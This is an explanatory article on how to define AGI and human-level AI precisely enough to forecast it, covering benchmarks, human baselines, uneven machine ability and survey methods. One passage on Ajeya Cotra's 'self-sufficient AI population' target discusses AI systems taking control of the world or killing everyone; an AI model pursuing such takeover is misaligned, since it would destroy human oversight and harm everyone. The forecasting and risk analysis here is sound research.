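# Defining intelligence and reasoning well enough to forecast when machines will match or exceed people

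## What a forecast of human-level machines has to specify

Forecasts of human-level machines estimate when computers will match or exceed people in mental work, or how likely they are to do so by a given date. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around these forecasts, which come mainly from surveys of AI researchers, websites where volunteers post and update probabilities, and models that project trends in computing power or test results. Most concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Definitions of AGI differ on how wide the range must be, how well the machine must perform, and what evidence would be enough.

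A *forecast target* is the event whose date or probability someone is forecasting. An election or an eclipse needs little definition, because everyone will agree afterwards on whether it happened. Human-level machines are harder to define, but a loose definition does little harm while machines are far from that level. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and nobody in 1985 needed a careful definition to see that he had been wrong. Once machines can do a good part of the work, however, people who agree on every fact about a machine can still disagree about whether it has reached human level.

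The forecast date also depends heavily on the choice of target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for one version of human-level AI and 2116 for another. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked it. They do not think definitions explain all of the disagreement, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different dates even when they share a definition. Fixing the target will probably not make forecasters agree, but it would let them see what they disagree about and, eventually, who was right.

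### Dictionary definitions and operational definitions

A dictionary definition describes how people use a word. For example, according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, a glossary from October 2026, some researchers use "AGI" for a system that has reached a human's level of learning, reasoning and cognitive performance. That definition is good enough for following the news, but it is not much help in deciding whether a particular machine qualifies, because it doesn't specify which human to compare the machine with, or on what.

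An *operational definition* lists the observations that would show something is present. The dictionary definition of fever is an abnormally high body temperature, but doctors on a ward may use an operational one, such as a reading of 38°C or more. That threshold is partly a convention, and a patient at 37.9°C may be quite ill, but two nurses with working thermometers will agree on whether a patient meets it.

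*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, is a fairly detailed attempt to make "human-level AI" testable. It divides human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give the same broad set of unpublished tasks to the machine and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate what percentage of the sample the machine beats. Forecasters could then define "matches people" as scoring above the sample's median in all ten faculties or, much more strictly, at the 99th percentile in all ten. Nobody can yet carry out the full procedure, and Burnell and colleagues themselves find large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and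 control of its own thinking).

### Settling a forecasting question

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events. Each question has *resolution criteria*, the written rules for settling it as yes, no or a date. An author writes the question and criteria, and forecasters post probabilities. When the event happens or the deadline passes, someone checks the evidence against the criteria and declares the outcome.

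Once the outcome is known, forecasts can be scored. One common rule, the Brier score, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it did not. The score requires a value for *o*. If half the readers think AGI has arrived and half think it hasn't, they will disagree about which of those scores the forecaster earned, and nobody learns whether to trust the forecaster next time. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

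Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting platform cannot cleanly resolve "reaching AGI", so it has to substitute concrete conditions that are narrower than the broad idea. They argue that narrower targets are easier to hit and that this probably makes the dates on such platforms earlier than those in surveys. The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that set a lower bar than many definitions do. The argument seems right for those criteria, but narrower targets are not always easier. Some Metaculus criteria include robotics, for example, and a machine could satisfy a definition limited to mental work long before it satisfied those. In either case, the 2033 forecast is for meeting the platform's specific criteria, not for reaching AGI in some wider sense.

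### Where the term AGI comes from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on how new technologies might set off an arms race. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant AI that equals or surpasses the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He did not require the machine to be conscious or resemble a brain, only to be able to replace human brains in tasks such as running a factory or planning a battle. He also doubted that AI would ever stop at the human level, and thought it likely to develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". Burnell and colleagues quote his definition without the words "industrial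 or military", which makes it broader.

The term spread by another route. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on attempts to build AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". In a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalls that he found this title too edgy, since narrow AI, which is built for a single job, is also real. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" and the book to 2005, while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give 2001 and 2007.

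In the book, AGI meant systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were built. This definition doesn't compare machines with people, so a machine could meet it while performing well below any human worker. Gubrud's definition could be met by a machine with no self-understanding. The term therefore referred to at least two different events almost from the start. Goertzel acknowledged that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means.

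The two senses have since diverged further. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. On that view AGI has already arrived, and Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced it in 2023. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, holds that a truly intelligent system should learn from far less data than today's models need, so for him AGI is still to come. The two could agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

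### Three definitions and three events

Three current definitions set very different targets. OpenAI's founding charter, as Sarma and colleagues summarise it, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in terms of economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others based their definition on a model of human intelligence from psychology. According to Fortune (2026), they divided general intelligence into ten domains and scored AI models on them, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 57%. Holden Karnofsky defines "transformative AI" by its consequences. Many writers distinguish it from AGI, but Sarma and colleagues include it in their list of AGI definitions.

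| Definition | What has to happen | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AI systems can do most economically valuable work at or above human level | Samples of real work |
| Hendrycks, Bengio and others | A system matches a well-educated adult across ten mental domains | Test scores |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Economic and social statistics |

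One machine can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Long-term memory is one of the weakest domains for current models on the Hendrycks tests. If a model kept that weakness but its makers added software that takes notes and looks them up, it might do most paid work and still fail the domain test. A model that passed both could still have no transformative effect if the company that built it kept it in-house for legal or strategic reasons.

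Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability existing, being deployed, and affecting society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster than motors and wiring, so the delay may well be shorter for AI, but it won't necessarily be zero.

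One response is to drop the term "AGI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "not a super useful term" in 2025, according to CBS News. A forecaster can easily do without it, provided they describe the event they are forecasting.

### The vocabulary of testing

That description usually has to refer to tests. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems, such as 200 chemistry questions worth one point each. *Saturation* occurs when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Similarly, if every pupil in a class gets 19 or 20 out of 20 on a spelling test, the teacher can't tell who spells best or how any of them would do on harder words. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which makes it hard to tie a ten-year forecast to one.

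*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. An algebra exam has little of it if the pupils have already seen the answers, because the exam then measures memory. The same problem arises when a language model's training data contains the test questions, which is why Burnell and colleagues want unpublished tasks. Difficult English also lowers an arithmetic test's construct validity, for people and machines alike, because the test then partly measures reading.

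A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the machine, under stated conditions. Suppose 200 adults each get one hour to solve 20 puzzles, the median score is 12, and 150 of them score below 15. A machine that solves 15 in an hour is above the median and has beaten 75% of the sample. Among 200 mathematicians, the same score might put it near the bottom.

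The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without any instructions in words. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Going by these two results, the answer to "Will any system score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" is yes with the second harness and not yet with the first, and the question doesn't specify which one counts. Burnell and colleagues compare the difficulty to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what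 people will use. A forecast can use either approach if the forecaster states which one.

### What "machines will match people by year X" leaves blank

The simplest version of the forecast, "machines will match people by 2035", leaves out seven details that someone has to specify before anyone can settle it.

1. Which event? If this stays open, one forecaster means a prototype in a laboratory, another means mass unemployment, and their dates are not comparable.
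2. Which ability? "Intelligence" can mean knowing a lot or learning new things quickly, and a machine may have much more of one than of the other.
3. Which people? The bar can then sit anywhere between a typical adult and the best specialist alive, and a machine might need years to get from one to the other.
4. Under what conditions? Without a rule on time, tools and cost, a machine with a search engine may end up competing against a person with a pencil.
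5. Which tasks? Optimists and sceptics will each pick the tasks that suit them, and both will have honest evidence.
6. How reliably? One lucky run might count as success, although a machine that gets each step right nine times in ten, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, finishes a ten-step job only about 35% of the time.
7. Who decides? The company that built the machine can announce success and its critics can deny it, with no procedure for ending the argument. When two technology executives declared in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted.

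Different specifications of "human-level" can give dates many years apart, because machines are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If machines gained on people at the same pace in everything, almost any specification would give nearly the same date.

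## Why machine ability does not line up with human ability

Machines have never caught up with people at the same rate across all tasks. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Researchers now call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

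Hans Moravec was generalising from laboratory results. In the early 1970s, he recalls in *The Universal Robot*, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only had to reason performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen. The best robot programs did much worse than a six-month-old child, taking hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failing completely.

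*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* explains the mismatch partly by the fact that computers do arithmetic with as few switching operations as possible, while people do it laboriously. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer passed a billion digits within a few months. People had the advantage in vision. A single image could fill an early computer's memory and take hours to analyze seriously, while human vision did far more elaborate work many times a second. People find arithmetic harder than seeing because of how they are built, so ranking tasks by how hard people find them is a poor guide to the order in which machines will master them.

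The gaps are not the same ones as in 1988, but they persist. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner notes that the previous year's models scored around 50% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions designed to resist web search, yet struggled to determine whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Gupta's *A Gold-Medal Mathematician That Can’t Read a Clock* cites a later case from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which systems that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad read an analogue clock correctly 50.1% of the time.

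### What one test says about a person

People's abilities are uneven too, but they tend to be correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation across a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that either score can be calculated exactly from the other. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying quantities that account for many correlated scores. It usually yields one large general factor, *g*, when applied to people's test results, and this factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance (a measure of how much the scores differ).

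A person's score on one test therefore partly predicts their scores on others. At a correlation of 0.5, a vocabulary score accounts for only a quarter of the variance in a spatial puzzle score. A long and varied set of tests predicts better, and *g* strongly predicts job performance and educational attainment.

Psychologists disagree about why *g* exists. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates the well-established correlation between test scores from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Scores would also correlate if each test drew on many small processes and shared some of them with other tests. On either account, *g* describes how people differ from one another, and something built differently need not show the same links between abilities.

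Employers rely on such links without noticing. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that the usual assumptions about a candidate hold reasonably well when every candidate is an adult human. They fail for an AI system that has far more factual knowledge than any person but may still have trouble with an ordinary visual scene.

### The common factor in language models

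Language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, and this positive manifold looks stronger than the human one. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They compared scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. All 66 pairs of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The statistical model that fitted the data had one narrower ability beneath the general factor, combining knowledge and reading, instead of the four they had expected.

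The tests may explain some of the difference from people. The typical test had about 300 questions, too many for a tired person to answer well, and longer tests give less noisy scores. On the six shortest tests, the mean correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, a standard part of human test batteries, so they were also more alike than the tests in those batteries. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the factor.

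*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a lower figure using more varied benchmarks. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. The data covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, with missing scores estimated. The first component captured about half the variance, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. A much smaller second component, of borderline statistical significance, favoured models that were good at long tasks using software but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models took the top five places on this component, hence "Claudiness".

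These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the sample. If it runs from weak models from 2019 to strong ones from 2025, the later models will score higher on almost any benchmark, so the benchmarks will appear to agree. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Krakauer tried to reduce the problem by analysing four benchmarks one period at a time. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. The drop may mean that models are becoming more specialised, though Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm this.

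### Why models can improve together and stay uneven

A strong common factor might seem to show that machines are approaching human level as a whole. It doesn't, because the analysis compares models only with other models. Take some invented scores out of 100:

| | Chemistry exam | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 30 |
| Model C | 90 | 50 |
| Person 1 | 20 | 85 |
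| Person 2 | 30 | 90 |
| Person 3 | 40 | 95 |

Scores on the chemistry and clock tests correlate perfectly among the three models and among the three people, and a single factor accounts for all the variance within each group. But the best model scores 50 points higher than the best person on chemistry and 35 points lower than the worst person on clocks. When all six are combined in one sample, the correlation is −0.59.

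Factor analysis misses this because it normally starts by subtracting each test's average. The remaining scores show who does better on each test, but not which tests are hard. Model C gets 50 on clocks, but someone who had studied only people would expect it to get full marks, because among people ten extra points in chemistry go with five extra points on clocks. The same reversal occurs in real data. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many models have done the opposite, so no single scale can put both groups in the right order on both tests.

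### Where the unevenness comes from

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's Claude models, which were not exceptional at advanced mathematics after the company concentrated on coding agents. If the contingent explanation is right, a model's strengths and weaknesses largely reflect what its developer had data for and chose to work on.

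Training data is the simplest proposed cause. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, tries to show how it works by training a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. He writes each starting board and its solution as a string of symbols, and the model learns to predict the next symbol without ever seeing a tile or a grid. Nothing in this procedure pushes the model to find the same positions easy that people do.

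Another possible explanation is that answers are easier to check in some fields than in others. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Toner points out that this works very well where software can check whether an answer is right, as in mathematics and much of coding. Rewards are much harder to write for business strategy, where results take years, or for planning a child's summer camps. Later results fit her account. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, written in autumn 2026 by the management scholar Ethan Mollick, reports that AI went from terrible to superhuman at mathematics problems in 30 months but remained quite bad at writing long texts.

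However, that comparison can't separate the effects of rewards from those of data. The Korea Times opinion piece *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) observes that coding, mathematics and weather forecasting all have plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right answers. A better test would measure the same model's unevenness before and after reinforcement learning.

The evidence is thinnest for weak learning after training. People learn a job by doing it, whereas a model mostly has to work from what it learned in training and what fits in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Toner describes a colleague who manages a research centre's finances at Georgetown University. The colleague has to know several awkward web portals, which guidance documents are out of date, and whom to call for an exception, and little of that is written down in one place. *Unresolved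 Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) also lists memory among the limits of current models. The low memory scores on the Hendrycks tests suggest the same weakness. So does GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved its reasoning, though that result also suggests that ordinary software can fill some of the gap.

Other proposed causes affect where AI is useful more than what it can do. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan stresses the harm errors cause: a research assistant that drafts a flawed report does less damage than a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing. Toner adds hostile settings, where someone is trying to make the system fail, and work that needs hands-on experience.

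### Measuring unevenness

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. Gupta reports that on tasks within the model's ability, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* puts the improvement in performance at up to 40%. On a task designed to fall outside the model's ability, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

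GPT-4 is long out of date, so those numbers are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers also deliberately looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks were. Its lasting contribution was to show that a model could mislead skilled professionals on one task while helping them with work that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the same thing on a smaller scale, where a model answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) compares models across scientific fields to look for unevenness within one kind of work, generating scientific ideas.

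Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, propose a single number for it. For each task they calculate

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *x* is the model's score, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. A *z* of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the human average. They cap *z*, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the capped values:

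*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)²]

where *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average *z*. A model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task has a *J* of 0. Human unevenness drops out, because each task has its own human average.

Their worked example uses the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles:

| Model | *z*, mathematics | *z*, visual puzzles | Average *z* | *J* |
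|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the difference between the two scores. The newer model improved at both tasks but much more at the puzzles, so its *J* fell. Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about Gemini.

The example also shows how much the index depends on the people in the baseline. The mathematics score compares Gemini with expert contestants, who are far better at competition problems than most adults. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and *J* would be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one. The cap also becomes a problem as models improve, because a system that reaches it on every task gets a *J* of 0, meaning perfectly smooth, even if it is ten times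 further ahead on some tasks than on others.

Units are a deeper problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale. On an interval scale, every point represents the same amount of change, as every degree does on a thermometer. The *z*-score's unit comes from the spread of human scores, which is reasonable for comparing machines with people. But it means that a fall in *J* from 1.50 to 0.91 is a 40% reduction in unevenness only relative to that spread.

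### Five tasks and several dates

An invented example shows what unevenness does to a forecast. Suppose human-level ability consists of five tasks, and everyone agrees that machines match people at them in 2005, 2018, 2024, 2028 and 2041. The date of "human level" still depends on the rule for combining them:

| Machines match people at | Five equal weights | Last task 55%, the others 11.25% each |
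|---|---|---|
| At least one task | 2005 | 2005 |
| Most tasks, by weight | 2024 | 2041 |
| All tasks | 2041 | 2041 |

With equal weights, the third task takes the total to 60% in 2024. If the last task carries 55% of the weight, the other four add up to only 45%, so machines don't pass the halfway mark until 2041. Someone might choose that weight if, for example, the last task is physical work that takes up most of the working day.

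If the last task carries 49% of the weight, machines reach "most" in 2028, and if it carries 51%, they reach it in 2041. Two people who agree about what every machine can do can therefore give dates 13 years apart because their weights differ by two percentage points. Majumdar (2026) makes a general version of this argument in *The Relativity of AGI*. He defines generality as performance averaged over a stated distribution of tasks, which plays the role of the weights here, and argues that a claim of AGI is undefined without such a distribution. He also argues that people fail any formal test of generality, since they do badly at tasks such as large-scale arithmetic.

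If the five dates had been 2029, 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2031, the choice of rule or weights could have changed the answer by at most two years. But Toner expects uneven progress to put large gaps between the dates when machines meet different definitions of AGI.

### Will the gaps close?

Some people expect unevenness to fade. Toner, who disagrees, summarises their main arguments. Once AI can automate AI research, it can work on whatever it is still bad at. Companies will then be able to hire "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that do everything a human remote worker does, without reorganising anything. Morris and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and remove its remaining weaknesses. On this view, the weakest abilities should improve fastest, and the dates when machines meet different definitions of human level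 should move closer together. Morris and colleagues suggest that systems with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until they cost less than people, and then quickly replace people in all kinds of work.

Toner thinks large gaps may persist for a long time, even if AI eventually beats people at most or all things. She argues that the causes above, such as a lack of checkable rewards or written context, won't disappear just because models get better at mathematics. She expects the order in which abilities arrive to matter a great deal, and teams of people and machines may stay useful for years because people can cover the machines' weak spots. Morris and colleagues also expect unevenness to last, and think uneven systems are more likely to complement workers than to replace them. This view would fit Epoch AI's contingent world, in which models could keep improving at everything,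 but only while developers kept paying for each improvement separately.

Reports from late 2026 offer some evidence for each side. In November, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, defining AGI only by intellectual work on a computer. Mollick still found important areas where the model was much worse than people, though he no longer attributed this to simple errors. TheZvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

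Such reports can't show whether unevenness is growing or shrinking, because critics look for whatever the latest model does badly. As long as any gap remains, they will have a striking failure to write about, even if the gaps are closing quickly. Epoch AI suspects a similar bias in benchmarks, because the ones that top models fail tend to attract attention. A fairer test would set a broad list of tasks and human baselines now, give the same list to each new generation of models, and check whether the weakest results catch up with the strongest.

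## Choosing the event, and how far the choice moves the date

Because machine ability is uneven, reaching human level could mean many events. They differ in kind as well as in difficulty, so a forecaster has to choose one before estimating a date.

The first choice is among the three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish: the *existence* of a capability, its *deployment* in widely used products or working routines, and its *transformation* of society. Each stage needs different evidence. The evidence for existence comes mostly from tests, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests can establish the broad, real-world abilities that people worry about most. Deployment can be measured with usage figures, such as the 100 million users ChatGPT had within two months of its launch. Transformation appears in economic statistics, which arrive late and also reflect many other causes.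 Some people would prefer to track an input, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Governments can observe that more easily, but the same amount of computation can produce very different abilities, and a company could stay just below a threshold to avoid crossing it.

The right stage depends on what the forecast is for. Sarma and colleagues think safety and security measures should be based on capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people use it, but that labour and education policy can wait for measured economic effects. Waiting seems reasonable for unemployment benefits, which a government can change in a year, but less so for medical training, which takes a decade. In war games from 2024, participants' policy recommendations also varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

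### Events defined by ability

The best-known target of this kind is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Because the definition covers every task, the date depends on the last one machines master. HLMI is therefore a poor early warning for anyone worried about a particular ability, such as hacking, which machines could acquire long before then.

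In an earlier survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gave "HLMI" a much weaker definition, which machines meet once they can do most jobs no worse than an ordinary worker would. It covers most professions instead of every task, and it sets no condition on price. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues use this weaker definition to describe the AI Impacts results, so the surveyed researchers appear to have forecast an easier event than the one they considered.

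*Full automation of labour* (FAOL) is the other target in the AI Impacts surveys. It arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", and an occupation qualifies "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". A forecast of FAOL could inform very long-term decisions about pensions or a tax system that depends on wages. But it would give only the earliest date at which human labour could become unnecessary, because employers might take decades to replace people. Survey respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", although Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. Since the machines only need to be possible to build, FAOL might even come slightly before the existence stage.

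*Top-human-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) would match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all mental tasks, including learning new skills. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses it in its models. Sarma and colleagues call it a higher bar than HLMI, which is true of Müller and Bostrom's version but less clear for the AI Impacts version, which also includes physical work. A brief by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines AGI similarly, as automating the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that take months. Either target would be more useful than HLMI to an employer of office workers, since neither requires robots that can do physical work.

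### Automated coding and AI research

An *automated coder* could do all the programming at an AI company. *Automated AI research* also includes deciding what to investigate, designing experiments and interpreting the results. These abilities are much narrower than HLMI, but they could make every other target arrive sooner, because AI that does AI research may speed up the development of better AI. Forecasting them would help an AI company decide when it needs stronger controls on its own systems, and a government judge how much warning it will have of later developments.

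Even here, a small change in the criterion makes a large difference. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses a scale of automation from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its AI research and development is at level 3 ("AI collaborates") or above. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a stricter Anthropic measure, the share of work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

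Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink their longer timelines once AI systems have "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. If collaboration with AI counts as substantial automation, Anthropic has passed that threshold. If the AI has to do the work with little supervision, Anthropic had reached about half the threshold by August. Planners who adopted this threshold without specifying the level of automation could disagree about whether it had already been met.

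Figures for code can mislead in the same way. By November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. That doesn't make Claude an automated coder, because the remaining share may contain the hardest problems, and people may still decide what to build and whether it works. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, but this measures how much work the agents did, not how useful it was. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

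### Events that depend on use and consequences

*Transformative AI* is the main target defined by consequences. Forecasters often make the comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution measurable by choosing a threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. METR's brief lists other economic definitions, including $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in the world economy. These targets suit a finance ministry or a pension fund, which cares about economic effects rather than what a model can do in a laboratory.

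However, they measure much more than AI. An excellent system might earn little profit if five competitors sold equally good ones, and a war unrelated to AI could hold down growth. It is also unclear which system should count as transformative. A model that would have transformed the economy over twenty years might be replaced by a better one that does so in two, in which case the earlier model was capable of the transformation but didn't cause it.

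Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes a target that combines ability with deployment, which is a *self-sufficient AI population*. This is a set of AI systems, with the chips, power stations, robots and factories they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, make chips and eventually find new materials and sources of energy.

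Cotra chose this event because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so the date bears directly on the risk of human extinction. She acknowledges that AI might take control earlier, while still depending on people for physical work, and she doesn't want anyone to delay safety measures until self-sufficiency is obvious.

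Cotra's target includes deployment because a model might be able to run a power station while people still ran them all. She expects the gap between ability and deployment to be short, since AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own operations. Someone who expects regulation or slow construction to delay deployment would give a later date, even if they agreed with her about what AI could do. The target is vivid enough to reveal that disagreement, but a bet on it would be hard to settle because nobody can run the experiment. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period when people still do a few jobs and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them.

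### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts has run four rounds of its survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues caution that these researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Of the respondents, 1,714 answered questions about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Each gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

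*F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *Fᵢ*(*t*)

where *Fᵢ*(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that the event will have happened by year *t*, and *N* is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year when *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. It was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

These dates, which Sarma and colleagues call medians, are the points where the averaged probability curves reach 50%. The word "median" suggests instead that half the respondents expected the event sooner and half later, and the difference matters when opinion is split. If four of ten researchers are certain that an event will happen in 2040 and the other six are certain it will happen in 2150, the average probability is 40% from 2040 until 2150, so the headline date is 2150. If two of the six switch to 2040, the average reaches 60% in 2040 and the headline date moves 110 years earlier.

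Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that many respondents gave FAOL almost no chance of arriving by 2100, while many others were almost certain it would. The 2116 date may therefore reflect very few people's views.

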